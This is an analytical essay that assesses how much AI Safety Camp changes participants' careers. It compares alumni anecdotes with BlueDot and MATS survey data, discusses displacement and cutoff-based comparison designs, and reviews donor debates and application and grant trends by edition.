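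Others were less sure. Chris Leong said it was impossible to know how much his later opportunities, including a fellowship, depended on the project he had led. Tristan Williams could not say either, but two of his team members moved into AI safety, and at least one of them had told him that the project was a significant part of the decision.

### Why alumni may misjudge the camp's effect

Hepburn was looking back more than five years, and people forget details over much shorter periods. A commenter called Sam remembered finding collaborators at AISC3 for a survey on how AI could cause a catastrophe, but the organisers list what appears to be the same survey under AISC4. If people disagree about which edition a project belonged to, their memories of how likely they were to change careers are probably even less reliable.

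Bushnaq's estimate is also open to interpretation. On the AISC11 page he called it "plausible" that he would never have worked in AI safety without the camp. About a year earlier he had written that there was a good chance of this. Suppose that "plausible" means 10 percent and "a good chance" means 40 percent. Suppose also that he stays in the field for ten years, and that if he had entered it without the camp, he would have done so a year later. The expected gain from the camp is then 1.9 years of work on the first wording and 4.6 on the second, although he may have meant the same thing both times.

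Gratitude probably raises the estimates. Hepburn, who later worked with Linsefors, was also vouching for a former colleague. The commenters also knew how their stories would be used. Ellen thanked Gil for his story and said he would add it to the organisers' list of impact anecdotes and quote it at the top of the page. One donor said he had offered money partly because of the strong comments from alumni.

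Alumni can't observe how their careers would have gone without the camp, even if they remember everything accurately and feel no loyalty to the organisers. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) used three American experiments on employment programs to check how well people judge a program's effect on them. The experiments had comparison groups, so the economists could estimate how much the programs had helped different kinds of participants. They compared these estimates with participants' own opinions of how much they had been helped. In two of the experiments, they found essentially no relationship. In the third, they found a modest one, mainly among older participants, and suspected that a better-worded question was the reason.

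*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith et al., 2020), a paper on one of these experiments, found that participants gave a program more credit if it had provided more services, if they were doing well afterwards, and if their situation had improved since they joined. These clues are sensible but misleading, because some participants' situations would have improved without the program.

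AI safety alumni have the same kinds of evidence for judging a program's effect as people in American job programs, though the two groups differ and some alumni know their field's job market very well. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. Someone who joined the camp as a student in those years and later found a job would see a big improvement since the camp, whether or not the camp had caused it.

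### Thirty hypothetical alumni

To see how much these errors matter, suppose that 30 alumni of a camp now work in AI safety. Six of them would never have entered the field without it, and each will work there for ten years. Another 15 entered a year sooner than they otherwise would have, and the camp made no difference to the remaining nine. The camp has then added

6 × 10 + 15 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 75 person-years.

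Now suppose that three of the six were wrong about themselves, and would have found their way into the field a year later. The total becomes

3 × 10 + 18 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 48 person-years.

The camp's estimated effect falls by more than a third because an evaluator misjudged three people out of 30. Errors about the length of a delay matter much less. If all 15 people in the middle group had entered 18 months sooner instead of 12, the original total would rise by 7.5 person-years, whereas moving one person out of the "never" group lowers it by nine.

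An evaluator with limited time should therefore focus on the people who say they would never have entered the field without the camp. Hepburn's and Gil's estimates are valuable to the camp, but a few cases like Bushnaq's could outweigh many like theirs. Of the three, only Bushnaq was unsure whether he would have entered the field without it.

### What BlueDot did with career plans

Applicants to the 2022 alignment course run by BlueDot Impact, which offers introductory courses on AI safety, described their experience and career plans before it began. When BlueDot studied the course, it could compare what people did later with those stated plans, which were a better baseline than alumni's memories.

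BlueDot received 450 applications for the course and made 342 offers. Its staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 they surveyed the alumni and looked through LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts. They concluded that 123 alumni were now working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

BlueDot did not credit the course with all 105. In their applications, 85 had said that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot counted them as accelerated. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. After reading their survey answers, BlueDot's staff believed that "most" of the 20 would not have been in the field without the course, but the end of the write-up gives the number as 20. The course converted about 4 percent of the people it accepted if "most" meant 14, and about 6 percent if the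 number was 20.

Because the study looks people up online, it does not depend entirely on who answers a survey. Splitting the 105 is also far more cautious than crediting the course with all of them. But the method assumes that people's plans when they applied show what they would have done without the course, which could overstate or understate its effect. Some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety anyway, since ChatGPT came out ten months after they applied and the subject was suddenly in the news. Some of the 85 might have given up without the course. Applicants also have a reason to sound committed, so a few may have claimed a plan they did not have.

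Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in the subject, so the organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps it caused.

The method would probably find few conversions at AI Safety Camp. Steiner's interviews suggested that most participants had been thinking about alignment for a year or more, so they would tend to mention AI safety in their career plans. BlueDot's rule would then count nearly all of them as accelerated, including anyone who had wanted to enter the field for years but would have given up without a team. The camp could reduce this problem by asking applicants for more than a yes or no, so that it could distinguish someone who has turned down other offers to work on alignment from someone who would like to try it some day.

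The camp's editions are also smaller. If AISC9 had converted 6 percent of its 159 participants, that would be nine or ten people, and misjudging three of them would change the result by about a third. But the work would only involve reading a few hundred application forms and looking up the applicants online.

### What MATS asks its alumni

MATS has published more survey data about its effects on alumni than the camp has. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46 percent) responded. Of those 72, 78 percent were working on alignment or a related area, whether in a job, in an internship or independently.

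By coincidence, 78 percent also said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The question was about publications, not careers, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. The figure also combines the two answers, so someone who ticked "possibly" and meant a one-in-five chance would count as much as someone who was almost certain that their post depended on MATS. Only 10 percent said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said one to six months.

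Because many alumni didn't answer the survey, the share working on alignment could fall within a wide range. If the 72 respondents were 46 percent of alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total. Of the respondents, 56 reported working on alignment, so the share would be 36 percent even if no other alumni did. The true share is probably much higher, since some of those who didn't respond may also work on alignment, but how much higher is unknown.

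MATS also asked alumni whether the program had harmed their prospects, a question the camp's forms do not appear to have included. Most who answered said no or praised the program. One said the experience had been slightly negative overall and had slowed their involvement in AI safety. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70 percent sure this was a good thing. A program that asked only about benefits would have counted this person as a success.

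MATS asked scholars in its winter 2023–24 program what they might have done that winter instead, and let them choose several answers. Twenty-four percent chose independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 percent chose a job at a technology company outside alignment. This question is easier to answer than one about an entire career, because people often know what else they had applied for. But it covers only a few months, and someone who spends a winter at a technology company may still enter AI safety the following spring.

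A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses, of which MATS analysed 106. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's effect. It also says that alumni most often named professional connections and a stronger résumé as benefits, but the table on the same page puts research or technical skills first with 32 mentions, ahead of résumés with 30 and connections with 24. Connections and credentials rank first only when several answers are combined.

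None of these surveys has a comparison group, so they are not much better than the camp's anecdotes at showing what would have happened otherwise. But their response rate or number of respondents is known, and MATS surveyed its alumni generally rather than relying on comments on a fundraiser, which the most satisfied alumni are most likely to leave. The camp could easily survey its alumni in the same way.

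### People who were already on their way

In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who audited 17 training programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), thought this might be the survey's most important result. People who would do research unpaid are the most likely to have found a way into the field on their own. A program that selects such people and then counts how many end up in AI safety may mostly be measuring how well it selects.

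The same argument applies to AI Safety Camp when it cannot pay stipends, but its participants give up much less than MATS scholars do. Many people would try something out for ten hours a week alongside a job without being set on a new career. The camp probably attracts a wider mix of people, including some who are only curious and some who cannot take several months off.

Arb, the camp's paid evaluator, seems to have recognised the problem. In a passage quoted by Thomas-Walters, it warns that the camp draws on people already interested in AI safety. Those who seem to have made a big leap into the field may therefore not have needed the camp to do so. Treating Arb's cost per new researcher as the cost of bringing in someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field ignores this warning.

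Other programs have also become more common. According to Bushnaq, who had discussed it with Linsefors, most people told the organisers before the first edition that training programs for AI safety were unnecessary. MATS began in the winter of 2021–22. A newcomer who misses out on the camp today might reach the same job a few months later through one of many other programs.

But not every applicant can choose between these programs. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 edition of MATS, which made around 120 offers. Tristan Williams thought he had probably been too inexperienced to lead a project at SPAR, another program, while the camp accepted him largely because of his idea. Linsefors argued that far more people want to work on AI safety than there are opportunities, and that many would learn more from an imperfect project than on their own. If she is right, the growth of other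 programs has reduced the camp's effect most for the strongest applicants, who could get in elsewhere.

### Several programs, one career

Marius Hobbhahn, one of the Apollo founders on the camp's alumni list, also attended MATS. MATS quotes an alumni response saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and a MATS staff member attributes the response to Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn has said that the camp influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, though less than MATS did.

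Both programs could be right. Suppose that Ines, the invented web developer, took an introductory course before she joined the camp, and that she will work in AI safety for ten years. If she needed both programs to leave web development, each can truthfully claim all ten years, and their claims add up to 20. If either program would have been enough on its own, neither made a difference given that the other existed, so each should claim nothing, even though she would still be a web developer if she had attended neither.

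This matters little to a donor to one program, who only needs to know what would happen if that program closed. But it becomes a problem when someone adds up the claims of many programs to judge the whole field, or divides each program's spending by its own claims to see which is cheaper.

People often attend more than one of these programs. In a collection of 647 alumni profiles from nine later-stage fellowships, including MATS, 139 people had done at least one other fellowship. Nine people had gone directly from MATS to AI Safety Camp or from the camp to MATS. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey described their current work as an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp. MATS could count that person as a success while the camp counted them as a newcomer.

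### Who would have had the job instead?

Even when the camp does bring someone into the field, the field may gain less than it seems to, because a research organisation that hires one applicant turns down another. Thomas-Walters argues that a job counts as growth only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. The alumni surveys at best provide evidence on the first condition, and none of the 17 programs in the audit had published anything on the second.

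The second condition matters more when good candidates are plentiful. The audit cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026. That is about twice the "over a thousand" people 80,000 Hours counted in the whole field in 2025. The estimate will count some fellows more than once, and the field has presumably grown since 2025, but many fellows must be competing for the same junior posts. Żurek's review suggests that the field has a greater shortage of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers than of junior researchers.

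In the example of the 30 alumni, if half of the 48 added person-years were in posts that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field would gain only 24 person-years. This may understate the gain, because the candidate who lost out to Ines might find another job in AI safety or start something new. An employer also gains if Ines is slightly better than the next candidate, or if her camp project makes her easier to assess. Several people made this last point in reply to the audit, and Thomas-Walters agreed that it was a real service to employers.

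Displacement is less of a concern for alumni who create their own jobs. AI Standards Lab, which grew out of an AISC8 project, did not take anyone's place, although its grants could have gone to other people. A team that starts something nobody else was planning probably adds more than the same number of people hired into advertised jobs. Gil said that European standards for AI would be a lot weaker without the lab's work, but he works there, and nobody independent seems to have checked.

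The simplest way to find out about displacement would be to ask employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking them, at the time of hiring, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. For the camp, that would mean contacting a few dozen organisations, several of which have hired only one of its alumni.

### Comparing participants with people who just missed out

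Of the 17 programs in the audit, which included AI Safety Camp, none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the documents and checked the figures against the live pages. The audit contains at least one mistake: it describes the camp as never having had a grant from a major funder, but FTX's Future Fund had supported it. The finding about comparison groups is easier to disprove, because any program could have replied with a link to such a comparison. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied with survey results. A member of the program ML4Good said the audit had prompted them to publish an impact assessment. It has no comparison group either, but they said they would aim to include one for the next cohort.

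Thomas-Walters proposes that programs compare the applicants they barely accepted with those they barely rejected. The two groups should be similar, because ratings of applicants are imprecise. In one case the audit cites, a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the two people who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If people in the accepted group are much more likely than those in the rejected group to be in AI safety 18 months later, the program is the most likely reason.

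Researchers have used this method for early-career grants and for a start-up accelerator. Programs wouldn't need a new survey, since they have the old scores and can look up people's jobs online. But they would need a legal basis for using application data this way, such as fresh consent.

At AI Safety Camp there is no single line between acceptance and rejection. Each lead chooses a team, and a lead who needs a lawyer will rank applicants differently from one who needs a programmer. The organisers could instead ask every lead to name the last person they accepted and the first they turned down. With 32 projects, AISC10 would have given them 32 people in each group. Suppose that 20 percent of the rejected group and 30 percent of the accepted group later worked in AI safety. The standard error of the difference would be

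√(0.2 × 0.8 / 32 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 32) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

The result would be 10 percentage points, give or take about 21, which is consistent with anything from some harm to a very large benefit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size, the organisers would need about 290 people in each group, or nine editions as large as AISC10. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data from several programs, which would give a usable estimate for training programs in general but a much less precise one for the camp.

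A commenter who had worked with ML4Good raised a different objection, that nobody like the best participants is ever among the rejected. The commenter expected the best three people in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter asked whether the method would miss the effect on outstanding applicants, Thomas-Walters replied that they are the most likely to succeed without help, so the program's own contribution may be largest near the admission cutoff. None of the three offered data. A comparison near the cutoff helps more in deciding whether the camp should take 20 more people than whether it should exist.

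A lottery would make the two groups more alike, though the sample would be as small as before. A lead with eight suitable applicants for four places could choose three and draw the fourth at random from the other five. Kidd did not want to randomise admissions to MATS because its mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing whom they work with, and because he thought too little time remained before very advanced AI to risk a weaker cohort. Camp leads might also object, but drawing one place per team would make little difference to them if they could not rank the remaining candidates, and the organisers could announce the rule in advance.

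In an older follow-up of rejected applicants, Future Academy, another career program, contacted the 30 strongest people it had turned down, and only 14 replied. Ten of them had not done anything similar to the program, and the group's career scores were 40 percent lower than the participants'. This is consistent with the program having a real effect, but the organisers had chosen the participants because they looked stronger, and replies from the other 16 might have changed the result.

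Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a survey of people at AI companies and safety organisations, along with promising newcomers. The grantmaker (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. It gave them no list to choose from, so they could equally well name a partner or their own curiosity. In 2023, 60 percent named at least one program or organisation that the grantmaker's team was funding. However, people who named a program as an important influence might have had the same careers without it, and the survey could not reach people who had tried a program and left the field.

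For AISC12, the organisers could start by asking on the application form how likely applicants think they are to be working in AI safety in two years, and what they will do if no team accepts them. Applicants would answer before gratitude to the camp could influence them. Two years later, the organisers could look up everyone who applied, including the people they rejected. If rejected applicants had given themselves a 40 percent chance on average and only 25 percent were in the field, the organisers would know that applicants tend to be too optimistic about entering the field without the camp, and could lower the accepted applicants' forecasts accordingly.

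## Do the early editions' results tell us about the later ones?

A donor deciding whether to support the next edition can extrapolate from past ones or look at the new projects and the people leading them. The organisers knew of 29 jobs among the 410 people in the first nine editions, or 7.1 percent, so a donor who extrapolates might expect about 11 jobs from a camp of 150. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the LTFF, preferred to look at the new projects and their leaders because he thought the camp had changed too much for its record to be a good guide.

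### Habryka's evaluation

Habryka explained his reasoning in January 2024, in a comment that another user copied into the discussion of Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal. He felt good about the LTFF's grants to earlier camps. For a later edition, which he thought was 2023's, he looked at the listed leads and teams, and almost none of the leads or research directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant.

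The new format was part of Habryka's reason for giving the projects so much weight. Because leads propose the topic, pick the team and run the project, an edition depends heavily on who they are. Habryka thought the leads were markedly worse than in past years, so he was not comfortable forecasting from past impact, as he believed Arb had done. He also generally lowered his expectations for camps after 2021.

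This is a sensible way to judge a changed program, but it relies on the evaluator's judgement of research that has not happened yet. Bushnaq also looked very briefly at the AISC9 projects and thought they were no worse on average than those in his own edition, AISC6, even though established mentors had proposed the AISC6 projects. It is unclear how closely Habryka looked. In its appeal for AISC10, AI Safety Camp told donors that an evaluator, apparently Habryka, had been too busy and had only guessed that most of the projects would not interest him much. The two accounts may describe different funding rounds.

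AISC8's results are inconclusive. One of its 14 teams became AI Standards Lab and raised $594,000, which fits Habryka's view that only a few projects were worth funding. But his method would have worked only if he had picked that team in advance. A random choice of three teams would have included it 21 percent of the time. Habryka did not name his favourites in the comment, so nobody can check whether he would have done better than chance.

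### The dispute in January 2025

The argument resumed on LessWrong a year later, when the organisers were raising money for AISC11. A former participant wrote that they could not support the camp because of Ellen's campaigning against AI art and AI development. Habryka thought trying to stop AI was reasonable, but he objected to Ellen himself. He found Ellen's arguments that nobody can keep advanced AI safe incomprehensible and overconfident. Habryka said he would otherwise have considered filling the funding gap himself. His best guess was that closing the camp would be slightly good, and he hoped someone else would start something similar.

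Another commenter asked why Ellen's views should matter when the camp had a strong track record. Habryka replied that the last few editions had their own track record, which he thought was negative overall, though he wasn't very confident. He said that many people close to the camp thought it had got worse, and that he knew of at least three or four conversations in which people had been hesitant to take part in the camp because of Ellen.

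Linsefors answered that each organiser could accept projects independently, and that Ellen had not yet accepted one that Linsefors would have rejected. The organisers also had little to do with projects once they started. Her answer addresses how the organisers choose among proposals, but not people who never submit one because of the camp's reputation. Linsefors asked Habryka what specifically had got worse. Bushnaq, who also disagreed with Ellen about whether AI can be controlled, had not heard of any decline and said that details might change his mind about donating. Ellen objected that a general negative impression gave him nothing specific to improve, and said that researchers were working on a mathematical version of part of his argument.

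In his replies, Habryka did not name any projects that showed the decline. Private conversations can be good evidence for the person who hears them, but other donors could not tell how many people had complained or which editions they meant.

### How selective should the camp be?

In the comments on AI Safety Camp's AISC11 appeal, Linsefors defended the camp's policy of accepting every project that meets a minimum standard. She was not surprised that someone could dislike most of the projects, but she expected people to disagree strongly about which ones were good. She thought the policy had produced both the few projects Habryka liked and the many he didn't.

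She also suggested other explanations for his change of mind. The new format might have led him to pay more attention to individual projects, or one edition might have had fewer projects he liked. He had also turned against funding the camp around the time money for AI safety became much scarcer.

The organisers are strictest about projects that might do harm, and Linsefors thought newcomers would learn even from weak projects. This is a reasonable defence of the camp as training but a weaker defence of it as an incubator, because a project can teach its team a lot without producing anything worth continuing.

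Chris Leong wanted more filtering, even though leading a project at AISC10 had helped him refine his research direction and his team had come up with ideas he would never have considered. He thought that insisting on a strong case for each project's impact would teach newcomers to think about impact themselves, and that researchers who can do this are much more valuable. The organisers could do this without predicting which projects will succeed, because they would only have to reject leads who could not explain why their project mattered.

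Filtering out bad projects would save donors little money. AI Safety Camp asked for $40,000 to run 25 projects at AISC11 and $70,000 to run 35, so each of the ten extra projects would have cost about $3,000 before stipends. Participants would lose more to a bad project than donors would. The average team at AISC10 had about five members, and if each worked 140 hours, the team would spend about 700 hours on its project.

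In 2025, another former participant argued that weak projects could also put off strong leads, quoting a colleague who thought that a camp trying to attract well-known researchers is only as strong as its weakest project. Linsefors replied that the camp was not trying to attract well-known researchers, since they can find collaborators elsewhere. The organisers have nevertheless become choosier, rejecting a larger share of research proposals for AISC11 than for AISC9.

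### Comparison with MATS

Thomas Kwa gave a reason to expect decline that was unrelated to Ellen. He argued that the camp was unlikely to attract the best people because MATS had improved and become more prestigious than the camp, and some newcomers were going straight to residencies at AI companies. Few such programs existed when the early editions ran, so part of the camp's early success may have come from people who would now go elsewhere.

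Marius Hobbhahn thought that MATS had more impact than the camp but guessed that it costs about 50 times as much, though he said he had done no research on this. At that ratio, the camp would need only 2 percent of MATS's impact to be equally good value. The ratio is plausible per person, since Linsefors's guess of $50,000 per MATS participant is about 41 times what AISC10 cost per team member. Nobody in the discussion had comparable figures for impact.

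Hobbhahn also thought the programs served different people. The camp is online and part-time, so it suits someone who wants to find out whether AI safety is for them before committing. He expected its projects to be worse because its participants were more junior. Another commenter pointed out that programs like MATS ask applicants about their research experience, and newcomers need somewhere to get it. Jay Bailey, commenting on the AISC11 appeal, called the camp the most cost-effective way he knew to turn money into AI safety talent, though he said his view was "largely based on vibes".

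One reader who at first found Kwa's criticism helpful later decided that comparing the camp with MATS was not very useful, because a healthy field would have several introductory programs. The comparison does at least show that the camp could lose many of its best applicants to MATS and still be worth funding, because it costs one forty-first as much per person.

### Signs of decline

The number of applications is the best available check on whether people have been avoiding the camp. AI Safety Camp reported steady numbers for 2022 to 2024 and a large increase for AISC10. Dividing team members by applications gives a rough admission rate.

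| Edition | Applications | Team members | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC6 (2022) | 229 | 45 | 20% |
| AISC8 (2023) | 219 | 65 | 30% |
| AISC9 (2024) | 222 | 122 | 55% |
| AISC10 (2025) | 405 | 156 | 39% |

The 2022 figure may include applications to AISC7, which would make the acceptance rate for AISC6 higher. The organisers also said that applications for AISC10 were up 65 percent, which implies about 245 applications for AISC9 and an acceptance rate of 50 percent. Either way, it was much easier to get into AISC9 than AISC6. Unless the applicants had improved, the average AISC9 participant was probably weaker. Participants also had less support, since according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, AISC9 had the most participants and the fewest staff of any edition up to then.

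This supports part of Habryka's case, but the jump in applications for AISC10 does not suggest that people were avoiding the camp in large numbers. A few strong candidates may still have stayed away because of Ellen without noticeably changing the total. Interest in AI safety also grew over these years, so even steady applications could mean the camp was attracting a smaller share of newcomers.

For results, the follow-up grants in the AI Safety Camp appeal allow a comparison by edition:

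AISC1 to AISC5: $324,000 for 121 participants, or about $2,700 each

AISC6 to AISC8: $1,034,000 for 130 participants, or about $8,000 each

AISC9: $20,000 for 159 participants, or about $130 each

Two projects, AI Standards Lab and the one Ellen leads on whether people can control advanced AI, account for most of AISC8's funding per team, which was about triple the previous figure. Without them, AISC8's figure would be about $1,000. AISC9's figure is much lower, but that edition had ended only nine months before the organisers published the list. At roughly the same stage, in December 2023, AISC8 had just $10,000 in grants, or about $700 per team, compared with AISC9's $20,000, or about $770 per project. AISC8 then received another $584,000, so it is too early to judge AISC9 by its total.

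Other results are no clearer. Participants were less likely to recommend AISC8 than AISC6, but the rating partly recovered at AISC9, and few people answered. The publication counts are too small to show a trend. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* mentions follow-up grants without giving a total, and the organisers do not appear to have published results for AISC11. But Kai Williams, who was on Domenic Rosati's AISC9 team, wrote that he probably would not have had this entry into AI safety without the camp.

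The early editions also varied in quality. Ellen considers the lowest-quality editions to be AISC3, when he was burned out, and AISC4, the hurried first online edition. Yet JJ Hepburn started at AISC3, and one of its projects later received $240,000 in grants. Bushnaq and Hobbhahn both attended AISC6, which ran in 2022, after Habryka's expectations had fallen. The camp clearly changed after AISC6. The published data do not show that its results got worse, but they end too early to rule that out.

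### How donors judged the evidence

Donors who had taken part in the camp, such as Leong and Bushnaq, could draw on their own experience, while others had to rely on what they read about it. In a prominent endorsement, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if he were going to back a program of this kind, "I'd start here". AI Safety Camp dates the endorsement to November 2024 on one donation page and to November 2025 in its appeal for AISC12. The organisers had already mentioned his recommendation in December 2024, so he formed his opinion before AISC10 began. His endorsement is good evidence of what people around him thought of the camp then, but not of how the latest editions turned out.

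Austin Chen gave a small amount to AISC11 as "retroactive funding", a reward for good work already done. A donor giving for this reason doesn't need to believe that past results predict future ones. Chen would have needed confidence in the coming edition to give more, but he had doubts because he knew few of the people involved, he disliked the campaigning, and Linsefors was leaving. He was also puzzled that other donors were not keener. Another donor, Jason, was puzzled by this too, but he offered money anyway because his pledge would take effect only if others together gave about 30 times as much.

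When donors treat each other's hesitation as evidence, a few early refusals can put off many people who have no other reason to doubt the camp. The former participant who worried about weak projects had talked to dozens of people who liked the camp but had become less sure of it because it lacked funding. Some of the funding shortfall had little to do with quality. Ellen said the camp had not applied to Open Philanthropy's regular programs because it did not fit them. It had made only a brief, unsuccessful request in early 2023 to replace its FTX money. An Open Philanthropy manager who had evaluated the camp later said the organisers' involvement in protests had not influenced the decision to turn it down.

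Donors could also support a cheaper version of the camp. In the discussion of *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025), Linsefors calculated that stipends made up 76 percent of the fully funded AISC11 budget and agreed that they provided not much more than 20 percent of the value. A donor could therefore refuse to pay for stipends without doubting the program.

SFF became more supportive. For AISC10, the camp received $30,000 from SFF's "speculation grantors", who can recommend smaller grants, but no main grant. SFF later offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. AI Safety Camp presented the offer as a sign of SFF's confidence in the camp's approach and record. The offer is some evidence of that confidence, but SFF's money depended on other donors giving too.

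The first $20,000 came from donors with different priorities from the camp's critics. Two gave a total of $15,000 for Stop/Pause projects, and a third gave $5,000 for any purpose. A later version of the AISC12 appeal showed $50,000 of the match unclaimed, by which time donors had apparently claimed about $60,000. Some of that was for AISC11, because the organisers had set aside the first matched funds for it. The LTFF will not make up any shortfall, because its managers have decided to close the fund, according to an announcement excerpted on the forum page for *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*.
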